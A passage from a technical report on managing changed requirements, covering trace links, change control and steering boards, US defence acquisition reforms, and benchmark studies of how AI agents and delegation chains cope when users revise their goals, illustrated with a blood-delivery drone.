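Flags work least well across organizational boundaries, where large programs may need them most. Even links between two projects in the same tool could cause trouble. Hotimsky kept business requirements in one DOORS Next project and system requirements in another, so the suspicion profiles had to monitor the links from both sides and users had to clear each flag twice. Another user in the same thread had more than 150 projects and objected to managing connections between them just to get flags.

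Separate tools make this harder. *Suspicion Profile*, another forum thread, describes testers who saw no sign that a requirement had changed until someone clicked a "reconcile" button in the test tool. In *Are there suspect links between Doors Classic and RQM?*, Schäfer (2018) was told that the older version of DOORS raises no flags on links to outside systems. According to IBM's *Standard links, external links, and collaboration links*, such links run one way only, so a supplier at the other end wouldn't see the link. These forum posts are individual accounts of older versions, and newer tools may do better. But Wei and colleagues report that in current practice, links between different kinds of tools often point to a whole model instead of the affected part. An engineer who learns that something in the battery model may be affected still has to search the model by hand.

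Event-based traceability, which Cleland-Huang and colleagues proposed, is a possible remedy. The owner of an item subscribes to the items it depends on, and a shared service notifies the owner when one of them changes. The battery supplier could subscribe to D2 and learn of the new mass without access to the rest of the project's database. The service could also notify AI agents.

Like links, subscriptions miss dependencies that nobody thought of. Whoever wrote D6 without thinking of distance wouldn't have subscribed to N1. A supplier can also ignore a notice as easily as a flag. Programs can reduce this risk by requiring the supplier to reply by a set date and state which version of the requirement it is now working to. If the battery supplier replies that it is still building to 6 kg, the project team at least knows that the two companies disagree. The supplier may have good reason to carry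 on, since its contract specifies 6 kg until someone with the authority to change it does so.

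## Change control boards

On most programs, that authority belongs to a change control board, also called a configuration control board. American programs largely follow the EIA-649 standard for configuration management, the work of keeping a product and its approved description in agreement. Revision C is SAE International's *Configuration Management Standard* (2019), although NASA's handbook still refers to revision B. The Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance* (2020) offers advice on the same work, but nobody can cite it as a requirement.

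The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Standard Process For Configuration Change Management (CCM)* (2024), which draws on both documents, is the best source for a detailed procedure. It is required throughout the center, which buys and supports Air Force weapon systems.

### Who decides

At NASA, the chair of a change control board must have authority over changes to the program. The other members represent the program's stakeholders and can make commitments on behalf of their teams. In the Air Force, the program manager normally chairs the board, and the members come from fields including engineering, safety, logistics, finance, contracts, testing, training and cybersecurity.

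On an Air Force change control board, the members advise and the chair alone approves, disapproves or defers a change. This makes one person answerable for the decision, but the chair also has to keep the program on schedule and so has a reason to turn down changes that users need.

The chair's power has limits. An Air Force chair can commit money only up to a set amount, and at NASA every affected stakeholder must approve a change to an external interface. A board also can't change a rule set by another organization. The drone's board can decide how heavy the drone should be, but it can't raise the aviation authority's limit of 25 kg.

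Broad membership on the board gives the project another chance to find effects that the trace links missed. Nobody from the battery team is likely to ask about D6, the requirement to keep the blood cold, but someone who runs a blood bank might well ask how much longer the flight will take.

### The path of a change

The Air Force process has a time allowance for each step. The table groups the steps on the path to approval.

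| Stage | What happens | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The program office receives a request, assesses it and decides whether to proceed | 3 |
| Formal proposal | The contractor, the users or an engineer prepare and present the full proposal | 31 |
| Specialist checks | Specialists assess cybersecurity and airworthiness | 14 |
| Classification | The office classifies the change as major or minor | 3 |
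| Impact review | Specialists assess performance, cost, schedule and risk | 21 |
| Decision | The board reviews the proposal, the chair decides and the office issues a notice | 22 |
| Implementation | The contracting officer amends the contract and the supplier does the work | No limit given |
| Check | The office confirms that the work is complete and updates the records | 30 |

The short first stage lets the office turn down a weak request before anyone spends a month on a formal proposal.

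NASA defines a major change as one with a significant impact, such as a need to modify delivered products or an effect on cost, safety or training. A minor change corrects or modifies documents or processes and leaves parts interchangeable. The Department of Defense's *Instructions for Preparation of Engineering Change Proposals Utilizing DD Form 1692* (2018) gives a much longer list of criteria for a major change, including any effect on performance, weight or airworthiness certification. The drone's longer range is a major change under this list because it affects all three.

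The proposal must also specify where the change takes effect, called its effectivity. This can be a quantity, a production lot, a serial number or a date. Suppose the health service has ordered 20 drones and the board approves a larger battery from number 11 onward. The correct battery mass then differs between the first 10 drones and the last 10. Drone number 4 still has the smaller battery, so it can't fly to a clinic 50 km away and back. The Department of Defense form therefore has separate boxes for new production and for retrofitting existing products.

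Approval alone does not change what a supplier has to build. In the Air Force, a contracting officer must first put an approved change into any active contract it affects. The office closes the change only after it has evidence that someone carried it out. NASA also audits the product against its documents, which can reveal a change that was documented but never made.

### Changes and waivers

A waiver releases a project from meeting a requirement but leaves the requirement in the baseline. Some NASA centers call this a deviation if it comes before the implementation phase. The Air Force calls both "variances" and limits each to a certain number of units or period of time.

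Suppose the first five drone batteries weigh 6.2 kg instead of 6 kg. The take-off mass is still far below 25 kg, so the project could accept them with a waiver. The waiver would leave D2 at 6 kg, so the sixth battery would have to meet it. If the board instead changed D2 to 6.2 kg, every later battery could weigh that much.

A waiver would be the wrong way to handle the 50 km clinics. It would leave N1 at 30 km and change no requirement's text, so the tool would raise no suspect flags and nobody would have a reason to revisit the battery or the cold box. Repeated waivers for the same requirement cause a similar problem, because the team is building to a standard the board never approved. The Air Force reduces this risk by asking for evidence that later units comply again.

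### The drone's hearing

The drone's board meets to consider a range that takes the drone to 27 kg, 2 kg over the limit. It has four options.

| Option | Take-off mass | What the health service gives up | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the payload to 1.1 kg | Just under 25 kg | Nearly half of each delivery | Health service |
| Cut the reach to 46 km | 24.5 kg | Clinics more than 46 km away | Health service |
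| Seek a different licence | 27 kg | Time, and possibly some freedom to fly | Aviation authority |
| Reject the change | 18 kg | Clinics more than 30 km away | Nobody else's |

If the payload were cut, two flights could deliver 2.2 kg, but the health service would also need a second, smaller battery for short routes. The battery for this version weighs 13.9 kg, so with 2 kg of blood on board the drone would weigh 25.9 kg and couldn't legally carry that full load even to a nearby clinic.

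The cold box makes the decision harder. If D6 requires another kilogram of insulation, that kilogram comes out of the payload, leaving only 0.1 kg of blood for a clinic 50 km away. With the full 2 kg, the drone's range falls from 46 km to 43 km. A board unaware of D6 could approve the smaller payload and learn months later that the drone it bought can deliver almost no blood to a clinic 50 km away.

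The board should therefore defer the change until the engineers know how much the new box weighs. If it weighs an extra kilogram, the payload option is useless. A shorter range is worth accepting only if some of the new clinics are within it. If they are all 50 km away, the sensible course is to reject the change for now, build the first drones for 30 km and ask the authority about a different licence.

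### While the board deliberates

The stages up to the Air Force's notice of approval take 94 days if each uses its full allowance and none overlap. The Air Force aims to finish in 90 calendar days or fewer, counted from when the office receives the formal proposal to when the chair signs the decision. That count excludes the month for writing the proposal and the time needed to amend the contract, so suppliers can wait much longer for new instructions even if the program always meets the target.

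Some changes can't wait that long. The Department of Defense form has an "emergency" priority for dangers that need action within about 24 hours and an "urgent" priority for those that need action within about 30 days. For software, a supplier can submit a preliminary proposal and ask for permission to start engineering work before the details are ready.

Other work continues on the old baseline while the board reviews a change. If the drone's builder finishes one aircraft every two weeks, it will complete six or seven during a 94-day review, all with the old battery. The builder is not at fault, because the old design is still the approved one. Stopping all work would be a mistake if the board then rejected the change.

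It is better to pause only the work that depends on the decision and would be expensive to undo. In this example, the builder can continue with the airframe, which is the same under all four options, but the buyer should hold any new battery order because the battery differs between them. The Air Force's 22-step process doesn't include deciding which work to pause, so a project would do well to add that decision when it accepts the request.

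People may also be tempted to keep changes small enough to avoid the board and its delays. Suppose the drone's board lets engineers approve any addition under 0.5 kg. Twelve additions of 0.4 kg, plus the larger battery needed to carry them, would take the 30 km drone from 18 kg to 25.2 kg without the board reviewing any of the additions.

All twelve would be major under the Department of Defense's criteria, because any effect on weight counts. This closes the gap, but nearly every physical change to an aircraft affects its weight, so the board could receive far more proposals than it can study. A running total might work better. Engineers could approve small additions themselves until they had used, say, half of the spare 7 kg, after which every addition would go to the board.

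People can also bypass the board by submitting a change on a different form. The Air Force forbids using a contract change, which is meant for matters such as price and delivery, to alter a technical baseline. It advises engineers to check each contract change, presumably because contract changes and technical changes are easy to confuse.

### Configuration steering boards

An ordinary board may be too close to a program to resist pressure for new features, or too junior to drop a requirement that a military service wants. In 2007 the Pentagon's acquisition chief introduced configuration steering boards, which place such decisions with senior officials. In 2008 Congress required annual meetings for the military departments' major programs. The law made each service's top acquisition official the chair, with members from the Joint Staff, the budget office and elsewhere.

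These boards had two tasks. The first was to stop unnecessary changes, and the 2007 policy required them to reject or defer any costly change unless someone found the money and time for it. The second was to consider "descoping", which means relaxing or dropping requirements to save money.

GAO found in 2011 that the services had held board meetings for 74 of their 96 major programs the year before. The Army held all 28 of its meetings, but the Air Force missed 13 of 31 and the Navy 9 of 37. The Navy held no meeting for the Littoral Combat Ship, explaining that the configuration was "locked". Senior officials were often absent from the meetings that were held. The Air Force's top acquisition official attended 2 of 18, and at least 22 of the Navy's 28 had nobody from the Joint Staff.

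Most programs with meetings did not find them useful for controlling requirements. Only 26% called them useful for preventing changes to requirements, and 35% for making necessary ones. The answers varied with a program's stage:

| The meeting was useful for | Programs in development | Programs in production |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing changes to requirements | 18% | 30% |
| Making necessary changes to requirements | 53% | 28% |

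During development, engineers are still learning what is possible, so a program benefits from senior people who can relax a requirement. Once production begins, each change disrupts a working design, so a board that refuses changes is more helpful.

The survey may understate the boards' value. Some officials told GAO that merely suggesting a meeting was enough to make people drop a request, which leaves few rejected changes to count. In one of the clear rejections in GAO's report, a board turned down about $26 million in new equipment for the LPD 17 amphibious ship.

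Program managers were reluctant to propose cuts. Officials described a culture in which a manager's job is to meet requirements, so proposing to relax one could look like poor management or poor service to the troops. Some managers also feared that identifying savings would lead to a smaller budget. The Air Force responded by requiring three or four descoping options from each program, but several program offices said they spent time preparing options they could not recommend.

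In 2013 the services held the required board meetings for 77 of 79 programs, although some of the Navy's meetings still had nobody from the Joint Staff or the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Among the 65 programs with adequate records, GAO found that eight had proposed changes, and the boards approved changes for all eight. Another four programs had deferred, reduced or otherwise modified requirements without going to the board. A senior board that meets once a year seems poorly suited to catching changes as they happen, and some managers told GAO that they dealt with requirements as issues came up.

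### Freezing or adapting

Freezing a program's requirements gives every team a fixed target and lets engineers finish a design before the next request arrives. GAO's 2011 survey offers some support for strict control. Of the 19 programs in which boards endorsed changes, only one reported higher costs as a result and two reported a delay. This could mean that the boards made people find the money and time first, or that only manageable changes reached the boards. The programs also reported these results themselves within about a year, which may be too soon for a delay to appear. The wider evidence linking changing requirements to large overruns is suggestive, but it has the same problems of cause and effect as the 2008 weapons survey and the Constellation frigate.

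The argument for adapting requirements is that a frozen requirement can become wrong. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary* says that by the time the military receives new equipment, the threat has changed and the technology is out of date. In 2025, GAO warned about programs becoming locked into rigid requirements, budgets and development approaches. It wrote in 2026 that leading commercial companies develop products in repeated cycles, regularly reassess the business case and invest more as a product proves itself.

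GAO's comparison with commercial companies is persuasive for products that a company can release in stages, but it is weaker evidence about warships. A study of leading companies may also leave out companies that used the same methods and failed.

The steering boards' own decisions provide better evidence for adapting. One board lowered the speed requirement for the Navy's Joint High Speed Vessel, which avoided a significant redesign. The Joint Strike Fighter no longer had to release weapons and fuel tanks at supersonic speed, which saved development and testing. The Army removed a winch from most versions of a truck and saved $9,535 per truck. Such savings are partly forecasts of costs that never arose, so nobody can check them exactly, although it is plausible that removing the winch lowered the truck's cost.

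These examples all involve relaxing requirements, while the LPD 17 board refused an addition. A program can therefore combine freezing and adapting by making additions hard and reductions easy, and saving new needs for a later version. The drone project could build its first ten aircraft for 30 km and design the next ten for 50 km. Deferring a new need fails when the first version has no value without meeting it, or when a safety problem can't wait for the second version.

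### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The US government has since moved toward adapting. The Pentagon's November 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* calls for letting program managers make "requirements trades". It also favors equipment that arrives sooner, even if it doesn't meet every requirement.

The main change in the Pentagon's Acquisition Transformation Strategy is the new post of portfolio acquisition executive, who oversees a group of related programs. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), these executives can move funding, make trade-offs to speed up delivery and waive standards not required by law or for safety. The strategy also proposes Capability Trade Councils. Crowell & Moring's *Highlighting Key Takeaways from the Pentagon Acquisition Transformation Strategy* describes them as a way to settle such trade-offs promptly with the department's leaders and the military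 services.

Congress wrote the new post into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The act also changed the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of senior officers that reviews what the services ask for. War on the Rocks, a defense-policy publication, reports that the council remains but is moving away from approving requirements that concern a single service. It also reports that the new executives must still work within the law and their services' existing budgets.

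The reforms could ease one of the problems GAO found in 2011, managers' fear of losing money if they propose a cut. Managers may be more willing to propose one if the executive can spend the saving elsewhere in the same portfolio. The reforms do less to change the belief that good managers never give up a requirement.

Faster decisions also carry a risk, because when fewer people review a change, there are fewer chances to notice that another program depends on the requirement. If the Air Force relaxes the range of a radio that Army vehicles also use, the Army needs to know, even if the radio belongs to an Air Force portfolio. Executives with the power to trade requirements will need impact analysis at least as much as the boards did.

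It is too early to tell whether the reforms work. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* notes that some of the act's provisions depend on new regulations, which can take two to four years or longer. Crowell & Moring says the strategy gives the department's components two years to move all their programs to the new model.

### When the need changes from above

A board can reject a request from an engineer or a supplier, but it usually can't reject a decision by the people who fund the program. It then has to work out how to comply. The Department of Defense form allows for this by giving "urgent" priority to some changes that carry out new rules from a higher authority. Under NASA's guidance in *SEH 6.0 Crosscutting Technical Management* (2019), engineers should analyze all of the project's plans for the effect on the baseline when stakeholders' expectations change significantly.

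A decision made above a change control board can leave it with little reason to meet. This happened with the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, an armored vehicle designed to carry Marines ashore. GAO found that the program had changed its requirements or specifications in fiscal year 2010 without holding a steering board meeting. Officials said there was no meeting because the Department of Defense had proposed canceling the vehicle, which also put any engineering work on the changes at risk of being wasted.

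A partial change of mind is harder to trace than a cancellation, which stops all work on the product. Suppose the drone project obtains its new licence and starts work on the 50 km version, with the extra kilogram of insulation. The health ministry, which funds the health service, then decides that vans will supply all clinics more than 30 km away, so N1 goes back to 30 km.

| Work for 50 km | What happens to it |
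|---|---|
| Order for 16.25 kg batteries | The buyer cancels it, if the supplier agrees |
| Range and motor thrust | Engineers recalculate them |
| Cold box with thicker insulation | The project can keep it, because it also works on shorter flights |
| Longer cold test | The result still counts |
| Launch rail | It needs no change |

Restoring the old baseline would be a mistake if the project keeps the new box. With the extra kilogram, a 30 km drone needs a 6.5 kg battery and weighs 19.5 kg. The old 6 kg battery would still get the drone home from the farthest clinic, but with about 14% in reserve instead of the 20% that S1 requires. A requirements tool that reuses earlier judgments would give no warning, because it would mark all six old links valid again.

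## How a single AI agent copes when the user changes their mind

A user can change an AI agent's task by sending another message, without approval from a change control board. The agent, a language model that can use tools such as a web browser or a database, then has to work out which earlier instructions still apply. It usually has only the conversation to work from, with no baseline listing the current requirements and no trace links showing which of its conclusions depended on an instruction that has changed.

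Since October 2025, at least five teams have published tests of how well AI agents cope when a user changes their mind. The agents in these tests work alone, which makes the problem simpler than when agents pass work on to each other.

### Five kinds of change

Suppose a user asks an agent to calculate the battery mass for the blood drone, initially for clinics 30 km away. Together, the tests cover five ways this request could change.

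| Change | What the user might write | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Added detail | "Allow a 20% reserve." | Combine it with the earlier instructions |
| Revision | "Make that 50 km, not 30." | Replace the old distance |
| Withdrawal | "Forget what I said about recharging at the clinics." | Drop the condition |
| Switch of task | "Now work out the take-off mass." | Start a new task, keeping the details that still apply |
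| Unstated shift | Nothing, although the user now wants 50 km | Find out by asking |

When a user adds a detail, the earlier instructions still apply, although an earlier answer may now be wrong. Revising or withdrawing an instruction is more like a change in stakeholder needs. If the agent keeps designing a battery for 30 km after such a change, it is pursuing a stale subgoal, meaning one derived from a goal that has since changed.

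### From a fixed task to a changing conversation

Most tests of language models give the whole task in one message and grade the answer automatically, for example by checking whether code passes a set of tests or whether a database query returns the right rows. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) reuse these graders for conversations in which the user's wishes change. They start from the final request and work backward.

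For the drone, their method would start with a complete question: what battery does the drone need to reach clinics 50 km away and return on one charge, with a 20% reserve? The answer is 10 kg at the simplified energy rate, ignoring the mass loop. A language model would separate the task from its details and generate a plausible wrong value for one of them, such as 30 km instead of 50 km. It could also generate an earlier task that shares some details, such as finding the flight time. A computer program would then spread these pieces over several messages, with the wrong value before its correction.

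By the last message, the user's request is the same as the original question, so the original grader still works. An agent that answers 6 kg has used the old distance.

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a similar method for a test called IntentFlux, and add conditions that the user later withdraws. They keep such a condition only if obeying it would change the grade. "The drone can recharge at the clinics" would qualify because it halves the battery's weight to 5 kg, but "Paint the drone white" would not.

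Both tests use simulated users, so it is hard to say whether agents would do better or worse with real people. In IntentFlux, a language model writes the users' messages, and a check of 100 messages found that 96% made the intended change faithfully. Tack and colleagues mostly attach stock phrases such as "One more thing" to the new detail. Real users may be vaguer or change several things at once, which would make them harder to follow, but they can also notice and correct a misunderstanding, which scripted users do not do.

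### Eight models on IntentFlux

The main IntentFlux test has 125 tasks, including programming, school math, database queries and summaries. Each task has a single-message version and three conversation versions with increasing numbers of changes. In the last message of each conversation, the user asks for the answer without repeating the final request. The table shows how often each model's answer was fully correct.

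| Model | Whole task at once | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 34% | 24% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58% | 37% | 38% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 38% | 32% | 26% |
| GLM 5.2 | 58% | 37% | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 38% | 26% | 22% |
| HY3 | 59% | 33% | 30% | 20% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64% | 45% | 31% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59% | 29% | 24% | 23% |

Every model did much worse once the user had changed the request. In a larger set of 627 tasks that Zhang and colleagues used to set the difficulty levels, the hard conversations averaged 2.2 replaced values and 2.5 withdrawn conditions over 37 turns, which is not an extreme number of changes.

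The scores in the first column are close to the realistic maximum, because 42 of the 125 tasks ask for a summary or a description of a table, and such answers rarely earn full marks. Gemini 3.5 Flash never earned full marks on those 42, so all the tasks it solved were among the other 83. It solved 79 of them (95%) when it received everything at once and 33 (40%) after a hard conversation.

The test is too small to rank the models. On the hard conversations, Gemini did best and Claude Opus 4.7 did worst, but they were only ten tasks apart.

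Zhang and colleagues tested whether long conversations confuse a model even when nothing changes. They gave Qwen3.5-122B the complete final task in the first message, then sent neutral messages confirming that nothing had changed until the conversation had as many turns as the ones with revisions. On a scale from 0 to 1 that allows partial credit, the model averaged 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in the long conversations without changes and 0.469 in those with revisions. Length alone therefore explains little of the loss, except in math, where the model averaged 0.667 in both kinds of long conversation.

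Revisions may explain only part of the 0.265 gap between the two kinds of conversation. In the control, the model reads the whole task in one message, but in the other conversations it has to piece the task together from many messages as well as handle the revisions.

Not every failure involves a stale subgoal. When Zhang and colleagues inspected the conversations, they found that agents often correctly left a withdrawn goal out of the answer. In tool-use tasks, a common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong place. The drone agent would make the same kind of mistake if it treated 50 km as the length of the round trip.

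### Which changes do the most damage?

Tack and colleagues tested nine models on math problems, database queries, web research and coding. Their main conversations had at most seven user messages, with two added details, two revisions and two switches of task. They also tested GPT-5.5 on each kind of change separately.

| Changes in the conversation | Math | Database queries | Web research | Coding |
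|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single message) | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Two added details | 96% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Two revisions | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Two switches of task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All six changes | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Revisions alone did little harm. Task switches did the most damage in math and database queries, while added details hurt web research most. Oddly, GPT-5.5 did better at web research with all six changes than with added details alone. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since there were only 100 research questions and 50 coding problems.

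Switches may be harder partly because models lose track of what the user wants. After each message in some of the math conversations, Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current goal. It was right 96% of the time with two revisions but only 82% with two switches. In a switch, the model has to drop the old task but keep the details that still apply.

IntentFlux conversations are much longer and include withdrawn conditions, which may explain why losses there are large even though the effect of revisions is small. Tack and colleagues found that losses grow as changes accumulate, so an agent that handles one correction well may still fail after several mixed changes.

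Tack and colleagues also tested the effect of conversation length. GPT-5.1 solved 87% of math problems in four-message conversations with three changes. Its score stayed almost the same, at 87.5%, when they extended the conversations to seven messages by repeating earlier ones, but fell to 82% when the extra messages introduced three more changes instead.

The sharpest drops were in coding, where three models solved no problems when the user changed their mind during the conversation. GPT-5.1 had solved 72% of the problems from a single message, Grok 4.20 had solved 84% and Mistral Large 3 had solved 56%. Tack and colleagues link such failures to agents running out of tool calls, which the study limited to 100 per user message, and give GPT-5.1 as an example. Most of the calls were used to search through the code, and fewer than 4 in 100 were used for work such as running tests or applying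 edits.

These zeros may therefore reflect the limit more than an inability to follow a changed goal. Tack and colleagues doubled the limit to 200 calls for two models that tended to reach it, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek then solved 76% of the problems with or without changes, and Kimi fell only from 86% without changes to 72% with them. Giving the three models that scored zero the same 200 calls would show how much of their failure was due to the limit.

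Newer models may cope better, but the improvement is uneven. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, scores in conversations where the user's request changed rose from 34% to 50% to 57% in web research, and from 0% to 62% to 80% in coding. In math they stayed about the same, at 82%, 83% and 80.5%, even though all three models solved at least 98% of the same problems when given them in a single message. Getting better at a task therefore doesn't always make a model better at following changes to it. More reasoning before each reply didn't help GPT-5.1 with math either, as it scored 82% with reasoning and 83% without.

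### Shifts that the user never states

In the tests described so far, the user eventually says what has changed. In Drift-Bench++, the test used in *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind IntentFlux), simulated customers can change their goals without saying so, sometimes because the agent's question makes them reconsider. Their first request may also be faulty, for instance because it omits a requirement.

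Each question the agent asks uses up some of the customer's patience, and each wrong proposal uses up more, so the agent has to limit both. The table shows how often an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded after the customer's goal changed. "Just Ask" is one of the simpler methods for getting an agent to ask questions.

| Tasks | Never asks | Just Ask | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 46% | 49% | 53% |
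| Retail customer service | 33% | 56% | 62% |
| Airline customer service | 29% | 41% | 41% |

Asking helped most in retail customer service, where the agent can change orders and other records. The airline results varied too much between runs to show which method of asking works best. Even with the best methods, agents failed after more than a third of users' changes of mind in retail and nearly half of those in shopping.

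Drift-Bench++ also measures "staleness", which covers failures that still match the customer's old goal. In online shopping, staleness was below 10% for every method, although at least 42% of tasks failed. Most failures therefore had another cause, such as a requirement that the agent never learned.

An agent can have a low staleness figure and still perform poorly, because it won't count as stale if it misunderstands both the old goal and the new one. The method with the lowest figure, 4.4%, also completed the fewest shopping tasks.

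Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 sessions in which real people used a commercial agent. Where two judges agreed, 23.7% of sessions showed some mismatch between what the user asked for and what they wanted. This figure includes requests that were unclear from the start, so it doesn't measure how often users changed their minds. The sessions contained every kind of shift that Drift-Bench++ models, which is some evidence that its simulated customers are realistic.

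Neither a requirements tool nor an agent can detect an unstated shift, but an agent can ask the user whether the distance is still right.

### Summaries, recaps and StateForge

Many agent programs shorten long conversations by summarizing them. This helped little on IntentFlux, though it might be expected to clear out old instructions. The table shows Qwen3.5-122B's scores, which allow partial credit, on the same medium-difficulty conversations with different kinds of help.

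| What the model receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| The final task in one message | 0.778 |
| The conversation and a correct list of the final goals | 0.549 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list of goals | 0.467 |
| A conversation shortened by OpenHarness | 0.392 |
| The full conversation with no help | 0.367 |
| A conversation summarized by Deep Agents | 0.354 |

A summary can keep both the old distance, "30 km", and the new one, "50 km", without making clear which is current. It can also drop the old distance but keep a conclusion based on it, such as "the battery weighs 6 kg". Nothing in that sentence shows that it depends on 30 km.

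Zhang and colleagues built StateForge for this problem. It uses a language model as a tracker. After each message from the user, the tracker updates a list of current goals, keeping what the user said separate from the conclusions drawn from it. If the user withdraws or replaces a goal, the tracker removes that goal and any conclusions that followed from it. When the drone's distance changed to 50 km, the tracker would delete the 72 km range, the 1,080 Wh of energy and the 6 kg battery. The agent reads the updated list just before the user's latest message.

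This is much like following trace links down from a changed need, and the tracker can also miss dependencies. For example, it might delete the battery mass but keep the insulation thickness.

StateForge raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.17 for the gain. Giving the model a correct list of the final goals raised the score further, to 0.549, so the tracker's mistakes lowered the score. Even with the correct list, the model scored far below the 0.778 it achieved with a single message, when it could not see the old conversation.

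Tack and colleagues repeated the correct current request to GPT-5.5 in every message. On database queries where the user switched tasks, this raised its score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored with a single message. For a short task, the best remedy may therefore be to open a new conversation and state the final request once. This is less attractive for a long task, because the agent would lose any useful work from the old conversation.

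Removing outdated conclusions may not be what makes StateForge work. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues compared it with two plain recaps that used the same number of model calls and a similar amount of text. StateForge scored 0.428 and the recaps scored 0.403 and 0.441, differences that could easily be due to chance. A recap is simpler, so it is the better first choice for tasks like these. Tracking dependencies might be more useful in longer projects, where an agent draws many more conclusions from each goal.

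Users can also provide the recap themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-122B on 100 tasks in simulated services such as food delivery and travel booking. Its average score was 0.697 when the user made no changes and 0.594 when the user changed the request. When the user changed the request and then restated it in full at the end, the score was 0.720. However, the agent fully completed 19% of tasks in all three cases, so the restatement helped it meet more requirements but not finish more tasks.

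Training may also help. Tack and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on math conversations with changes, and its score on them rose from 64% to 76%. Zhang and colleagues trained a larger model to keep track of goals without a separate tracker. Its score on changing conversations rose from 0.296 to 0.461, while its single-message score fell from 0.745 to 0.718.

### Changes that arrive after work has begun

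An agent may accept a new goal without achieving it. In *AgentChangeBench*, Rana, Man and colleagues (2025) simulate bank, airline and retail customers who change goals, for example from unlocking a card to disputing a charge. They count a "recovery" whenever the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't hand the customer over to a person, even if it doesn't achieve that goal. On the newly written airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92% of these changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 49%.

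Acknowledging a goal, like clearing a suspect flag, doesn't show whether anyone did the work. Claude acknowledged fewer switches than GPT-4o on these tasks but had a higher overall success score, 70% against 60%. The customers often announced the switch, which made it easier to notice. All three models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents.

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupt agents working on websites. Their test, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on sites that include a map, an online shop and a discussion forum. They first run each task without interruption and count the agent's steps. Then they replay the run and send the user's new message 60% of the way through.

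They tested six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Large 3 and a version of Qwen3. The table shows how many of the 165 tasks the strongest and weakest models completed.

| New message | Opus 4.5, without the message | Opus 4.5, with it | Mistral Large 3, without the message | Mistral Large 3, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added detail | 22 | 91 | 14 | 36 |
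| Revision | 4 | 89 | 4 | 29 |
| Withdrawal | 50 | 85 | 21 | 32 |

These totals are sums of the paper's outcome groups. They use the group definitions in the main text because the appendix definitions are reversed and would contradict the paper's success curves.

Opus made good use of the new messages, particularly the revisions. But Zou and colleagues graded every run against the final request, even when the agent never received the message it needed, so the low scores in those runs are unsurprising. A better comparison would give the agent the complete request at the start. Without that comparison, InterruptBench can't show whether Opus failed 76 of the revised tasks because of the interruption or because the tasks were already hard.

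Zou and colleagues also report that weaker models do worse when the interruption comes later. This is plausible, because the agent has more old work to correct by then. However, the paper gives identical results on every website for Haiku and DeepSeek at three of the four timings, which looks like a copying mistake. Haiku's overall score in those results is also about ten percentage points lower than the score given elsewhere in the paper for the same timing. The claim needs corrected figures before anyone relies on it.

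One of the paper's examples shows how old information can remain outside the conversation. An agent is comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user adds that the trip should start at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the map's "From" box and reports times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changes the box and has the map recalculate both times. A recap of the user's goals might not have been enough to prevent the error, because the old starting point was still on the web page.

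Correcting the map takes only a few clicks. Zou and colleagues chose interruptions that don't invalidate earlier progress, and the tasks are short, with a default limit of 30 calls to the model. The other tests also focus on reaching the right final result rather than on undoing finished work. An agent that had already ordered 6 kg batteries for the drone would have to cancel the order as well as redo the calculation. It would first have to recognize that the order depended on the 30 km distance, even if it had asked another agent to place the order.

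## How a changed goal gets lost in a chain of AI agents

Suppose the agent that sized the drone's battery has asked a second agent to order it. If the calculation is then corrected, someone also has to tell the second agent, which has to act on the message before the order goes out. A delegation chain is a sequence of agents in which each passes part of its task to the next, and the principal is the person or organization they act for.

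Suppose the health service, as principal, has agents run the drone project:

```
health service --> main agent --> battery agent --> buying agent
                        |
                        +-------> box agent
                        |
                        +-------> rail agent
```

The health service deals only with the main agent. When the service changes the distance from 30 km to 50 km, the news has to pass through two other agents to reach the buying agent.

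### Briefs, copies and reports

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, describe the usual arrangement, which the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all support. A main agent divides a task among sub-agents, which often work in parallel. Each sub-agent works in its own context (the text that a model can see) and returns a short summary, so the main agent doesn't have to read everything that the sub-agents read. Ding and colleagues judged that the main agent was efficient enough alone for 77 of their 166 test tasks. An agent working alone has no sub-agents to update when the goal changes.

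The agent that delegates is the parent, and the agent that receives the work is the child. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system in which the parent writes a brief, and the child sees none of the parent's earlier work except what the brief contains. The parent later sees the child's report but not the steps behind it. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a guide to Claude Code, describes a similar default, except that most children also load the project's standing instructions. Claude Code also offers a "fork", a child that starts with a copy of the parent's whole conversation.

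A brief can omit something the child agent needs, but a fork copies the main agent's context, including things the user has withdrawn. For example, if the main agent starts a new battery agent after the change and its brief asks for a battery with a range of 120 km, the new agent never sees the old range. A fork would see both ranges and every figure the main agent calculated from the old one.

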